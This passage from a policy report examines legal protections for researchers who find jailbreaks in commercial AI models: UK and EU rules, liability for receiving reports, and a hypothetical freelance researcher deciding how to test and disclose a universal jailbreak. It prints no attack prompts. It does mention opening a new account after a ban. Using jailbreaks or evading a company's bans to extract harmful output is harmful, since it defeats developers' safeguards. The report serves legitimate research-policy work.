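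In December 2025 the British government promised a statutory defence. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported in May 2026 that the planned version covered only the scanning of internet-facing systems. It would protect only British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people held, and they would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. This would do almost nothing for people who test AI models, because prompting a chatbot is not scanning and a tester who stopped at the first success could not measure how often a jailbreak works. The plans also required researchers to run tests personally and did not address tests run by AI agents.

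The government repeated its promise in the National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December 2026. The plan does not specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply, according to Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*. The government has not yet published the bill needed for the change, and none of the promised protection is law, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026).

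The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The commitment covers legal action and technical retaliation, which presumably includes bans. Evaluators have to meet conditions, including following the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The commitment appears alongside rules for giving selected evaluators access to models, so it may not protect someone who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account.

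### Whether receiving a report creates liability

Legal risk may also discourage companies from accepting reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. If a criminal used a jailbreak to plan an attack and the victims sued the developer, an email from six months earlier describing the same jailbreak would be strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Without such an email, the developer could more easily claim ignorance.

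Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, though it later backed away from the bill. The testimony is reasonable evidence that OpenAI cared about lawsuits, but it does not show that any company ignores jailbreak reports because of them. When xAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply to a report about chemical weapons, the cause may have been an overworked safety team.

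Ignoring reports carries legal risk. In a negligence case, a court can generally consider what a careful company would have known as well as what the defendant actually knew. If the company never answers a report, the finder still has a record of the email, and an automated reply helps prove that it arrived. A developer that assessed the report and built a mitigation could use the same record to show that it took care. Even a documented decision that no mitigation was practical would probably look better in court than no response.

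That is a good argument for answering reports that have already arrived, but a less persuasive one for inviting more. Companies can often only mitigate jailbreaks, so a company that encourages reports will accumulate a record of known weaknesses that it never fully fixed. Lawmakers could change the incentive by treating a prompt, documented response as evidence of reasonable care and the lack of any reporting channel as evidence against the company. A 2015 American law set a partial precedent by giving organisations broad protection from liability when they shared information for cybersecurity purposes.

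Britain may also reconsider who is liable for cyber breaches. In its October 2026 budget, the government promised to consult on the question in 2027, according to Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*. The government has not said whether it wants new rights to sue, new duties for vendors, or both. An agent exploit that leaks a customer's email would fit the idea of a cyber breach much better than a jailbreak that produces weapons advice.

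### A jailbreak found without a contract

Suppose a freelance researcher in Chicago finds a universal jailbreak for a commercial chatbot. The company that makes the chatbot excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty, has no safe harbour for AI research, and offers only an email address for safety concerns. The researcher has agreed only to the ordinary terms of service.

During the testing, nothing protects the researcher's account. The Justice Department's policy probably protects against criminal charges if prosecutors accept that the testing is security research, and the Copyright Office's reasoning would help against a claim under section 1201. Neither would stop the company from suing for breach of its terms. The main protection against such a suit is the bad publicity it would bring the company.

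If the company bans the researcher's account halfway through the tests, opening another one is not a section 1201 problem in the Copyright Office's view, but it weakens the researcher's position under computer misuse law because the company has clearly withdrawn its permission. Stopping and reporting the success rate measured so far would be safer. The researcher should also keep as little of the harmful output as possible, and avoid any test that could produce sexual images of children, because good intentions are no defence there.

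Reporting the jailbreak means admitting in writing to breaking the company's terms. The researcher could first ask the company, without giving details, to confirm that it will not sue or ban anyone for the report. If the company refuses or doesn't reply, the researcher could report the jailbreak anonymously through CERT/CC, though CERT/CC might decide that a jailbreak is outside its scope.

If the company then does nothing, the researcher has an advantage over participants in a biology bounty, who may have signed non-disclosure agreements. With no contract requiring silence, the researcher can warn other developers or the government. After a reasonable wait, the researcher could also announce that the model has a serious jailbreak and that the company has not responded. Publishing the working prompts would be much riskier. HackerOne defines good-faith security research as work designed to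 avoid harm to the public, and a researcher who had given criminals a usable attack would struggle to meet that definition.

A researcher in London would have even less protection from prosecution. The Record describes a British researcher who told a senior police officer about accessing a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups replied that nobody can get professional insurance based on such an informal assurance.
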